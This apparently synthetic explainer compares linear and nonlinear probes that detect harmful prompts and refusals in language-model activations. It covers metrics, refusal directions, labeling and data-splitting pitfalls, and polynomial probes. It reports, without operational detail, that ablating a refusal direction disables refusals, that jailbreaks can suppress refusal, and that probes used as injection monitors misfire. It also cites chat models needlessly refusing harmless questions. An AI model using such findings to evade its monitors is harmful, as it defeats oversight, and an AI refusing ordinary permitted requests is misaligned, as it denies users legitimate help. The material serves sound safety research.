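# Linear and nonlinear probes for detecting harmful prompts in language models

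## What a probe measures and why the shape of its boundary matters

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the internal activations of a neural network. In safety work on large language models, the label usually indicates whether a user's request is harmful or whether the model refused to answer it. Developers use probes as detectors, and researchers also use them to study what information a model holds at a given point in its computation and in what form.

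Probes need little extra computation to work as detectors, because they reuse numbers the model already computes. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language-model agents, in which a fast filter screens everything the agent's tools return and sends only what it flags to a slower check, such as a second language model. Anthropic uses such probes in many of its products to catch prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read. For other risks, developers have cut costs by more than a factor of ten by putting probes in front of larger classifiers.

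A linear probe, the simplest design, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and flags the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold. If each activation is treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, the probe's boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, has a curved boundary. The one in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) first passes the activation through a layer of simple nonlinear units, which produces the curve. A curved boundary can separate some arrangements of points that no flat one can. If a nonlinear probe scores higher than a linear one on the same prompts, the extra accuracy might reflect how the model encodes harmfulness or only what a more flexible classifier can learn.

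### From a prompt to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network), which transforms every position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, layer $\ell$ computes

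$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving aside some rescaling steps. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the blocks have added so far.

A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore produces 640 of these vectors, and researchers have to choose which to use. Late positions are a common choice because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the activations at an early token contain no information about later ones. Chat models also add a few formatting tokens after the user's text to mark where the reply begins, and the activations at those tokens can reflect the whole request.

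To train a probe, a researcher collects labeled prompts, runs the model once on each, saves the vector at a chosen layer and token, and fits a classifier to the saved vectors. The model's weights stay frozen, so any success comes from what the activations already contain, from what the probe itself computes, or from both. A probe should be judged on prompts it did not see in training. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), for instance, linear probes for kinds of harmfulness on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.89 accuracy on test data and 0.60 on prompts from a different distribution.

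### Scoring a probe

Suppose a probe sorts 200 prompts, half of them harmful, with this result (the numbers are invented):

| | Probe flags the prompt | Probe passes the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless (100) | 20 | 80 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here 170 out of 200, or 0.85. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful (90 of 110, or 0.82), and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags (0.90). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.86.

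All of these depend on where the threshold is set, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 1 means every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one.

The mix of prompts matters too. If the same probe, with the same error rates, is given 10,000 prompts of which only 100 are harmful, it still catches 90 but now raises 1,980 false alarms. Accuracy drops only to 0.80, while F1 falls to 0.08. A probe that never flags anything would reach an accuracy of 0.99. AUROC does not change, which makes it useful for comparing probes but risky to rely on when deploying one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026)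 found that linear probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when moved from a base model to two of its successors, but a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. Published injection probes for multi-turn agents have a related problem. They reach an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data, but when *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* tested six open models against closely matched harmless cases, probes with the standard training flagged most of those cases.

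The measured gap between two probes depends on the metric and the set of test prompts. A nonlinear probe may have higher accuracy than a linear one, even if it is no better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, because its threshold happened to land in a better place. The gap may also rest on very few prompts, since a difference of two percentage points on a 200-prompt test set amounts to four prompts.

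### Why anyone expects a flat boundary to work

The expectation that a linear probe will work comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. If that is right, adding a positive multiple of the direction to an activation strengthens the concept in the model's behaviour, and projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. A linear probe computes such a projection, so it would be the right tool for detecting the concept.

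The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature a model uses is a linear direction, while the weak version holds that only some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for current kinds of language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the weak version can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". They propose tying each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset, and stating how much error is allowed. For example, "harmfulness is linear" is too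 vague to test, but we can test whether a linear probe at layer 15 of a particular model recovers a particular harmfulness label on a particular set of prompts with at most 5% error.

Theory also doesn't establish whether models represent harmfulness linearly. The mathematical arguments that training pushes a model towards linear structure apply only to the last layer, but in experiments the clearest linear structure is usually in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

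The best-known case of a nonlinear probe beating a linear one depended on the choice of labels. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model on sequences of Othello moves and probed its activations for the state of the board. Nonlinear probes were highly accurate and linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then labeled each tile by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by whether it was black or white. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy with these labels, up from the 62–75% that Lee and colleagues give for the old ones.

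The model encodes whether a piece is "mine", which means black on one turn and white on the next, so a direction for "mine" points to the wrong colour half the time. A linear probe's flat boundary cannot correct for this, but a nonlinear probe can work out the colour by combining "mine" with whose turn it is. The nonlinear probe's success correctly showed that the model tracks the board, but misleadingly suggested that it does so with nonlinear features. The features were linear, but the researchers had trained the probe to predict colour instead of "mine". A harmfulness label could mislead in the same way if, for example, the model tracks topic and intent separately and the annotators' label combines them in a way that a weighted sum cannot reproduce.

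There is a further complication, which is mathematical. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate storing features linearly from being able to read them linearly. Let the activation be a sum $\sum_j z_j a_j$, where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its direction. A linear probe $b_i$ for feature $i$ then returns

$$z_i \langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle,$$

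and the second term is interference from every other active feature. Suppose a model has $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. With nonlinear decoding, a number of dimensions on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ is enough to recover them all. Linear decoding needs at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$, which grows almost with the square of $k$. So a nonlinear probe could in principle win even where the storage is perfectly linear. The result is about reading all $m$ features at once, though, and a model might well keep one important feature, such as harmfulness, unusually clear of interference.

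### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the linear view of refusal its most influential support in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones at each layer and token position, then kept the resulting direction that had the best effect on behaviour. In all 13 open chat models they examined, erasing that direction from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. They called the paper an existence proof and allowed that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

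Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) found several independent directions that each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produces nearly the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. Zhao et al. (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's internal signal of harm persists.

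A linear probe can add up evidence from several directions as easily as from one, as long as a weighted sum is the right way to combine it, so the later findings do not by themselves show that refusal is nonlinear. They do mean we can no longer presume that a single direction captures everything a probe could detect.

### Decodable, encoded, used

Arditi's experiment and a probing experiment support different claims, and the literature often runs the two together with a third.

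The weakest claim is that a label is decodable, meaning that some probe can recover it from the activations. This is close to trivial if there is no limit on the probe. The activations are computed from the prompt, and a person can usually judge from the prompt whether the request is harmful, so a powerful enough probe might compute the label itself from the activations of an early layer, before the model has computed anything similar.

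Saying that the model encodes the label in a certain form is a stronger claim, because it describes how the activations are arranged, whether along a line, across several directions, or on a curved surface. Restricting the kind of boundary the probe can draw lets us test this claim. If a linear probe succeeds on new prompts, the label is linearly readable at that layer, for that data. A failed linear probe is weaker evidence about the form of the encoding, as the Othello case shows.

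A probe can detect information just as readily when the model does not use it, since, as Barez and colleagues note, an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To show that the model uses the information, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes, as Arditi and colleagues did. Even then, a direction that controls refusal need not be the only way the model represents refusal, nor the best one for a probe to use.

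### What an accuracy gap could mean

If an MLP probe scores 0.95 and a linear probe scores 0.90 on the same held-out prompts, the gap has at least four possible explanations, and several can be true at once.

The model may instead encode harmfulness nonlinearly. For example, requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm might form separate clusters with harmless requests between them, so that no single flat surface separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Linear methods would then miss part of how the model represents harmfulness, and so would anyone who tried to monitor or erase it with one vector. This possibility is also a reason to compare linear and nonlinear probes. As Lee and colleagues observe, researchers who never try a nonlinear alternative cannot rule out that it would have revealed more.

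A probe may also score well by computing the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. An MLP probe has more capacity than a linear one, meaning that it can fit more different labellings of the same data, and Barez and colleagues warn that a complex probe may compute the property from spurious features. They add that with a small test set, even noise can look like success. A linear probe can also overfit. When there are fewer training prompts than coordinates in the activation, it can in general fit any labelling of the prompts perfectly, including a random one. This is why probing studies also train probes on arbitrary labels as a control.

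An MLP probe may also outperform a linear probe because the linear probe was fitted badly. A large enough MLP can reproduce any linear probe, so its best fit to the training data is never worse, but researchers compare the probes they trained, which may not be the best fits. Part of the gap comes from how the linear probe was trained if its inputs were poorly scaled, if it had the wrong amount of regularisation (the penalty that keeps weights small), or if it was made by a simple method such as subtracting one class's average from the other's, which ignores how the points spread around each average.

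Finally, the gap may come from the prompts. Harmful and harmless examples often come from different collections and differ in wording, length and topic as well as in harm. A nonlinear probe can exploit combinations of these cues, for example that "kill" suggests harm except near "process" or "Python". Its extra accuracy would then come from making better use of vocabulary. This concern already applies to linear probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested whether its probes detected anything beyond the words of a prompt and concluded "only partly". The probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

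## Choosing the label, the prompts and the activations

A researcher comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one first has to choose the label both will predict, the prompts to use and the activations to save. These choices can create or hide an accuracy gap between the probes, regardless of how the model encodes harmfulness.

### Harmful, refused or jailbroken

A harmfulness label describes the request, while a refusal label describes how a particular model responded to it. Some studies instead predict whether a jailbreak succeeded.

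A prompt's harmfulness and refusal labels usually match, because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They differ for "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?", which *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists among the harmless prompts that Llama 3 8B refused. The model replied that it couldn't provide information on severing someone's employment and suggested a career counselor. The harmfulness label is 0 and the refusal label is 1, so a probe's output can match only one of them.

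A prompt's refusal label can change from model to model, while its harmfulness label stays the same. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested several chat models on 250 purpose-written safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral 7B, without a system prompt, fully refused 0.8% and partly refused 0.8%. Researchers therefore need new refusal labels for every model. They also have to decide how to label replies that refuse and then answer, as when Llama 2 declined to promote "harmful or illegal activities" and then suggested ways to kill time at an airport.

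Many studies, including that of Zhao and colleagues, detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This is easy but unreliable. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested a keyword detector on replies to XSTest prompts and measured an F1 of 71.0 out of 100, against 98.1 for GPT-4 as a judge. Wrong labels lower the score that any probe can reach. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a more flexible probe may also learn them better.

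A harmfulness label sometimes depends on refusal unintentionally. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trained one linear probe for refusal and another for harmfulness on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model running as a research agent, and reported test accuracies of 89.19% and 91.12%. For the harmfulness probe, the harmful class consisted of harmful questions together with helpful answers, while the harmless class included harmful questions that a model had refused.

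In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) ran harmful and harmless prompts through six small instruction-tuned models and concluded from how the activations clustered that refusal is nonlinear. But they grouped the prompts by whether they came from a harmful or a harmless dataset, so the groups reflected what the prompts asked for, not whether the models refused. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts can separate without any refusal training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), linear probes on three base models with no safety training distinguished harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944. The AUROC for the safety-trained versions was only slightly higher, at 0.946 to 0.976.

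Detecting jailbreak success is a different task because the probe has to distinguish attacks that work from attacks that fail. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) concluded that the features behind success are nonlinear and specific to each type of attack, but this is little evidence about whether a linear boundary can separate ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

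Zhao and colleagues found that a model's activations correspond to different labels at different tokens of the same prompt. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and saved the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. The activations at both tokens can reflect the whole instruction.

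When the researchers left out the template tokens that follow the instruction, the refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

They then sorted prompts into four groups: refused harmful, accepted harmful, accepted harmless and refused harmless. Where the model behaves as intended, harm and refusal coincide, so those prompts can't show which of the two the activations follow. Zhao and colleagues used them only as reference points, averaging the activations of refused harmful prompts and of accepted harmless prompts at each layer. For any other activation $h$ they computed

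$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

which is positive when $h$ points more nearly towards the refused harmful average.

The activations clustered by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful prompts were on average closer to refused harmful prompts than to accepted harmless ones, and refused harmless prompts were closer to accepted harmless prompts than to refused harmful ones. Both relationships reversed at the end of the template. The harmfulness pattern held across the layers of all three models, while the refusal pattern appeared early in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, but accepted harmful and refused harmless prompts both clustered by harmfulness in every model only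 at the instruction's last token.

The choice of prompts weakens this evidence somewhat. All the refused harmless prompts and some of the accepted ones came from XSTest, so similar wording might explain why the two groups are close together at the end of the instruction. It does not easily explain why the refused ones move to the harmful side a few tokens later. The evidence from the accepted harmful prompts is less clear, because the researchers seem to have selected them separately for each token. The models accepted almost no AdvBench prompts with the full template, so the researchers added prompts from another benchmark, Sorry-Bench.

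They also changed the activations directly, using differences of averages as Arditi and colleagues had. The harmfulness direction was the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction was the difference between the averages for refused and accepted prompts at the end of the template. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one could make Llama 3 refuse harmless prompts, at rates of up to 94% for harmfulness and 100% for refusal, so this test alone could not distinguish them. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made the model begin to answer "Certainly" about harmless prompts, but when they added the refusal direction, it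 generally kept answering "No". However, they added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, and the refusal direction to all the tokens, because it had little effect otherwise.

Harmfulness directions vary more by type of harm than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A refusal probe at the end of the template may therefore need little more than one direction, while a harmfulness probe at the end of the instruction has to cover several that are only partly aligned. A linear probe might still manage this, but a nonlinear probe could improve on it more here than it could for refusal.

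Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness score as a detector, with reference averages computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The Qwen2 version detected 75% of jailbreaks that rephrase a request persuasively, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier. On jailbreaks built from fixed role-play templates, the Qwen2 version detected 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 detected 91.4%. Fine-tuning the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance made them accept harmful requests but hardly changed the harmfulness score. In such a model, the refusal labels therefore change while the activations at the end of the instruction stay much the same. The researchers call their paper an existence proof and note that they tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

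### What the main prompt sets label

The simplest way to label prompts is by the collection they come from. Hildebrandt and colleagues took harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 prompts for training models to follow instructions.

A probe can detect some other differences between two collections more easily than it detects harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two probes on two harmless collections, and on harmful and benign prompts from the same benchmark. The early-layer probe separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but reached only 0.643 on the harmful and benign prompts. The middle-layer probe separated harmful from benign prompts better (0.933) than it separated the two harmless collections (0.792), though 0.792 is still far above chance. An early-layer probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca could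 therefore score very well while mostly detecting topic.

WildGuardMix, a dataset by Rao and colleagues, makes this shortcut harder to use. Its 92,000 labeled examples include harmful and benign prompts, both as direct requests and as adversarial rewrites, and some of the benign prompts look unsafe. It has separate labels for harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal. Response harm and refusal need separate labels because a correct answer to "How do I kill a Python process?" and a needless refusal to answer it are both harmless.

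Three annotators judged each item in the test set. Their agreement, corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harm in the prompt and 0.50 for harm in the response. People evidently find it easier to judge whether a model refused than whether a request is harmful. GPT-4 checked the labels in the synthetic part of the training set, and human annotators agreed with it on 92% of the prompt-harm labels in a sample of 500. A probe trained on this dataset therefore learns largely from GPT-4's judgments but is tested against human judgments.

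In BeaverTails, the label belongs to the prompt and its response together. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had crowdworkers mark a question-answer pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories. As *CourtGuard* (2026) points out, a pair can count as safe even though its prompt is unsafe, provided the response removes the risk. The same prompt can thus appear in some rows as safe and in others as unsafe. If a probe receives only the prompt, it has to give the same answer for all of them. Let $n_i$ be the number of rows with prompt $i$ and $p_i$ the share of those rows with the label "unsafe". The best possible accuracy is then

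$$\frac{\sum_i n_i \max(p_i,\,1-p_i)}{\sum_i n_i},$$

and no boundary can beat that, however much it bends.

Papers do not always distinguish prompts from annotations of question-answer pairs. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025), which compares linear, MLP and polynomial probes on WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, describes BeaverTails as having 301,000 training prompts and 30,000 test prompts. Those figures count annotations of question-answer pairs, and the dataset has only 16,851 distinct prompts.

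XSTest has only 450 prompts, so it is more useful for testing than for training. Röttger and colleagues made its 200 unsafe prompts by changing the 250 safe ones as little as possible, for instance from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". They set the harmfulness labels by writing each prompt to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and they annotated each model's refusals by hand. The safe and unsafe prompts share much of their vocabulary, so keywords help a probe less than they do with AdvBench and Alpaca.

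### Ceiling effects

A nonlinear probe can improve on a linear probe's accuracy by at most the linear probe's error rate. If the linear probe classifies 99% of the prompts correctly, a perfect nonlinear probe gains one percentage point.

Oldfield and colleagues ran into this when they tested probes for Gemma 3 27B on 200 prompts from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The linear probe classified 198 prompts correctly (99%), an MLP probe 199 (99.5%) and a polynomial probe all 200. The test included no harmless prompts, so a probe that flagged everything would also have scored 100%.

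The same thing happens on larger datasets. On validation data from WildGuardMix, the linear probe for Gemma had an F1 of 97.83 out of 100, and the MLP probe gained only 0.48 of the remaining 2.17 points. The prompts may have been so easy that almost any probe could sort them, so a near-tie at this level doesn't show that the model represents harmfulness linearly.

Disputed labels lower the highest score a probe can reach. The linear probe for Gemma had an F1 of 82.28 on the BeaverTails test set. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on whether a pair was safe only 81.68% of the time. Agreement and F1 are different measures, so we can't calculate the maximum F1 from the agreement rate, but some of the gap between the probe's F1 and 100 probably reflects disagreement between people that no probe could predict. A useful comparison of probes needs prompts that are difficult for the linear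 probe and easy for the annotators, and those are hard to find in large numbers.

### Which token and which part of the layer

Probes usually receive one vector per prompt, most often from the last token. Zhao and colleagues found that the end of the instruction and the end of the template carry different information, so "last token" is too vague a description. Hildebrandt and colleagues grouped prompts as harmful or harmless, but they used a chat template and took the last token, where refusal probably dominates. The choice of token also depends on the model. A base model has no chat template. For QwQ-32B, *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* used the token that ends the model's reasoning, whose activation can reflect that reasoning as well as the request.

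Oldfield and colleagues avoided picking a token by averaging the residual stream over all $T$ tokens. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$, this is the same as scoring every token separately and averaging the scores:

$$w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big)+b=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(w\cdot h_t+b\big).$$

However, averaging dilutes short harmful passages in long prompts. Suppose the five tokens of a harmful passage score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. The probe flags a 20-token prompt containing the passage, which averages 0.25, but not a 200-token prompt, which averages −0.875. This could matter for jailbreaks, which often place a short request inside a long story.

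The equation no longer holds for a nonlinear probe, because scoring the averaged vector is not the same as averaging the scores of individual tokens. An MLP probe on the averaged vector has no access to individual tokens, so it can't reliably detect a harmful passage whose signal has been diluted by the averaging. If it beats the linear probe, that shows the averages have some nonlinear structure, which may not be present at any single token. In a chat model, an average that includes the template tokens also mixes the harmfulness signal with the refusal signal, and the template tokens make up a larger share of the average when the prompt is short.

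Researchers can also choose between probing the residual stream and probing the output of a single attention block. The attention output contains only what that block has just moved to the token, so it may lack information about the label that is present in the residual stream. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), the subconcept-probing study mentioned earlier, found that test accuracy was only 0.01 higher for attention output than for the residual stream.

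### Splitting the data

Researchers usually split their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing the probe's settings, and a test set. These sets have to be independent, but safety datasets contain many near-copies of the same request. If the training set contains a plain request to write a fake news story and the test set contains a role-play version of it, a probe can classify the test prompt correctly by memorising the story. An MLP or kernel probe can memorise more than a linear probe, so this leak is likely to widen the accuracy gap between them. All versions of one request therefore have to go in the same set.

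The adversarial prompts in WildGuardMix are rewrites of direct ones, so a random split can put versions of the same prompt in both training and validation. Another 17,821 of the training prompts appear twice, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. If those rows are split at random, with 80% for training and 20% for validation, about 80% of the validation rows will have an exact copy of their prompt in training. The overlap is worse in BeaverTails, which has about 20 rows per prompt and, on average, more than three crowdworker annotations per question-answer pair. With three annotations per pair, the same random split would leave 96% of the validation rows with an identical pair in training.

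Oldfield and colleagues used a random 80/20 split to choose their settings, but report final scores on separate test sets. On WildGuardMix with Qwen3 30B, the MLP probe led the linear probe by 1.80 points of F1 on the validation data (97.57 against 95.77), but the lead vanished on the test set (85.48 against 85.53). Repeated requests, the human labels in the test set or its different mix of prompts could explain this. With gpt-oss-20b, however, the MLP's lead grew from 0.84 points on the validation data to 1.16 on the test set.

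To prevent the leak, a researcher can give each original request an identifier, attach it to every rewrite, response and annotation of that request, and split the data by identifier instead of by row. Each matched pair in XSTest should share an identifier, as should all the tokens of a prompt when a probe trains on tokens separately. This leaves far fewer independent examples than rows. Shah and colleagues trained each of their probes on the tokens of 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts and set aside 10% of the data for testing. Splitting by prompt would leave only two test prompts per probe, while splitting by token would give a larger test set in which nearly every token has neighbours from its own prompt in the training data.

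## Building linear and nonlinear probes that can be compared fairly

After settling the labels, prompts and activations, a researcher has to choose which linear and nonlinear probes to compare. The linear probe deserves at least as much care as the nonlinear one, because almost any nonlinear probe looks good next to a badly fitted linear probe.

Every probe below computes a score $s(x)$ from an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates and flags the prompt if the score is above zero. Let $y_i$ be $+1$ if training prompt $i$ is harmful and $-1$ if it is harmless. Training usually means finding the weights that minimise

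$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i\,s(x_i)\big)+\text{penalty},$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that shrinks as the score moves to the correct side of zero, and the penalty grows with the size of the weights. The families of probe differ mainly in their formula for $s$.

### Fitting a flat boundary

All linear probes have the form $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$. The simplest way to get $w$ involves no minimisation at all. It subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one:

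$$w=\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}.$$

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction this way, and *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses the same formula to defend against jailbreaks. A classifier also needs a constant, $b$. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how best to fit linear probes, puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, so $b=-\tfrac12\,w\cdot(\mu_{+}+\mu_{-})$.

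The difference in means can fail badly when the points spread much farther in some directions than in others. Suppose the harmful activations are $(1,10)$ and $(1,-8)$, and the harmless ones are $(-1,8)$ and $(-1,-10)$. The averages are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so the probe scores each point by $2x_1+2x_2$ and gets two of the four wrong. The line $x_1=0$ separates the two classes perfectly. A nonlinear probe that classified all four points correctly would beat this linear probe by 50 percentage points, even though separating the classes doesn't require a curved boundary.

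Logistic regression avoids the problem by choosing $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

A linear support vector machine (SVM) keeps the same score and penalty but replaces the logarithm with $\max(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b))$. This loss is exactly zero for any prompt far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so only prompts near the boundary or on the wrong side affect the fit.

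The penalty strength $\lambda$ matters because the logistic loss may have no best fit without a penalty. If a flat boundary separates the training prompts perfectly, doubling $w$ and $b$ lowers every term of the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further, so the weights keep growing until the software stops. Gao and colleagues chose a penalised probe partly for this reason.

### What a curve can add

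Suppose one coordinate of an activation, $x_1$, is $+1$ if the user wants to set up a device and $-1$ if the user wants to disable it. Another coordinate, $x_2$, is $+1$ if the device is a bomb and $-1$ if it is a smoke alarm. Setting up a bomb, at $(1,1)$, is harmful, and so is disabling a smoke alarm, at $(-1,-1)$. The other two requests are harmless. A request is therefore harmful exactly when $x_1x_2$ is positive, a pattern known as XOR ("exclusive or").

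No linear probe can get all four right. For any weights and constant,

$$s(1,1)+s(-1,-1)=2b=s(1,-1)+s(-1,1),$$

because the weights cancel in both sums. A perfect probe would need the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative. The best a line can do is three out of four. The score $x_1+x_2-1$, for instance, misses only the user who wants to disable the smoke alarm. A probe with the single product term $x_1x_2$ gets all four. The Othello case had this structure, since the colour of a piece depends on the product of "mine or yours" and whose turn it is.

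A linear probe can represent most combinations of two binary features. If only setting up a bomb counted as harmful, the label would be an "and", and $x_1+x_2-1$ would be a perfect probe. For an "or", $x_1+x_2+1$ would work. Of the 16 ways to label the four points, only XOR and its reverse can't be separated by a line. So a linear probe won't necessarily struggle just because harm depends on both the action and its object.

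The example also assumes that the model has stored the two features but not yet combined them. If a later layer computes their product and adds it to the residual stream along a separate direction, a linear probe can read it there. A curved decision boundary may therefore help at one layer and add nothing a few layers later.

### Quadratic and polynomial probes

A quadratic probe adds a weighted sum of all products of two coordinates to the linear score:

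$$s(x)=b+w\cdot x+\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,x_ix_j .$$

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used a bilinear probe to predict grammatical links between words, so its score multiplied the vectors of two different tokens. Oldfield and colleagues put the same activation on both sides and restrict the weights to $W=A^{\top}A$, where $A$ has $R$ rows. The quadratic score is then $\lVert Ax\rVert^2$, which can't be negative. This probe can still solve the bomb and smoke alarm problem. With $A=(1,1)$, the harmful requests score 4 and the harmless ones 0, so a threshold of 2 separates them. But the score can't fall as an activation moves directly away from the origin, so the probe can enclose the harmless prompts and flag whatever lies outside, but it can't enclose the harmful ones.

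The main proposal of Oldfield and colleagues, the truncated polynomial classifier, has no such restriction and allows higher powers:

$$s(x)=b+w\cdot x+\sum_{k=2}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_r^{[k]}\big(u_r^{[k]}\cdot x\big)^k .$$

For each degree $k$, the probe projects the activation onto $R$ learned directions $u_r$, raises each projection to the power $k$, and adds up the results with weights $a_r$ that may be positive or negative. This low-rank form uses $R$ directions instead of a separate weight for every product of $k$ coordinates, so it is somewhat less flexible but has far fewer parameters. The main experiments use $N = 5$ and $R = 64$.

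The truncated polynomial probe is trained one degree at a time. Training starts with an ordinary logistic regression, whose weights are then frozen. The second-degree term is fitted next to minimise the same logistic loss, then frozen too, and this continues up to the fifth degree. The probe is called "truncated" because a user can stop evaluating the polynomial after any degree.

The polynomial probe is especially convenient for this comparison because it is exactly the linear probe, with the same weights, when only its first-degree terms are used. Adding the second-degree terms changes only the shape of the boundary. An MLP probe trained from scratch shares no weights with the linear probe, so a difference between their results may come from the optimiser, the settings or the shape of the boundary.

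One can also calculate how much each pair of coordinates contributes to the second-degree score. Oldfield and colleagues did this for a request for instructions on making a nuclear bomb, using activations from Gemma 3 27B. The total score was 18.11, which means the probe classified the request as harmful with high confidence. Two of the pairs that contributed most added about 0.005 each. The nonlinear part is evidently spread over a great many pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that people can't readily interpret the combinations.

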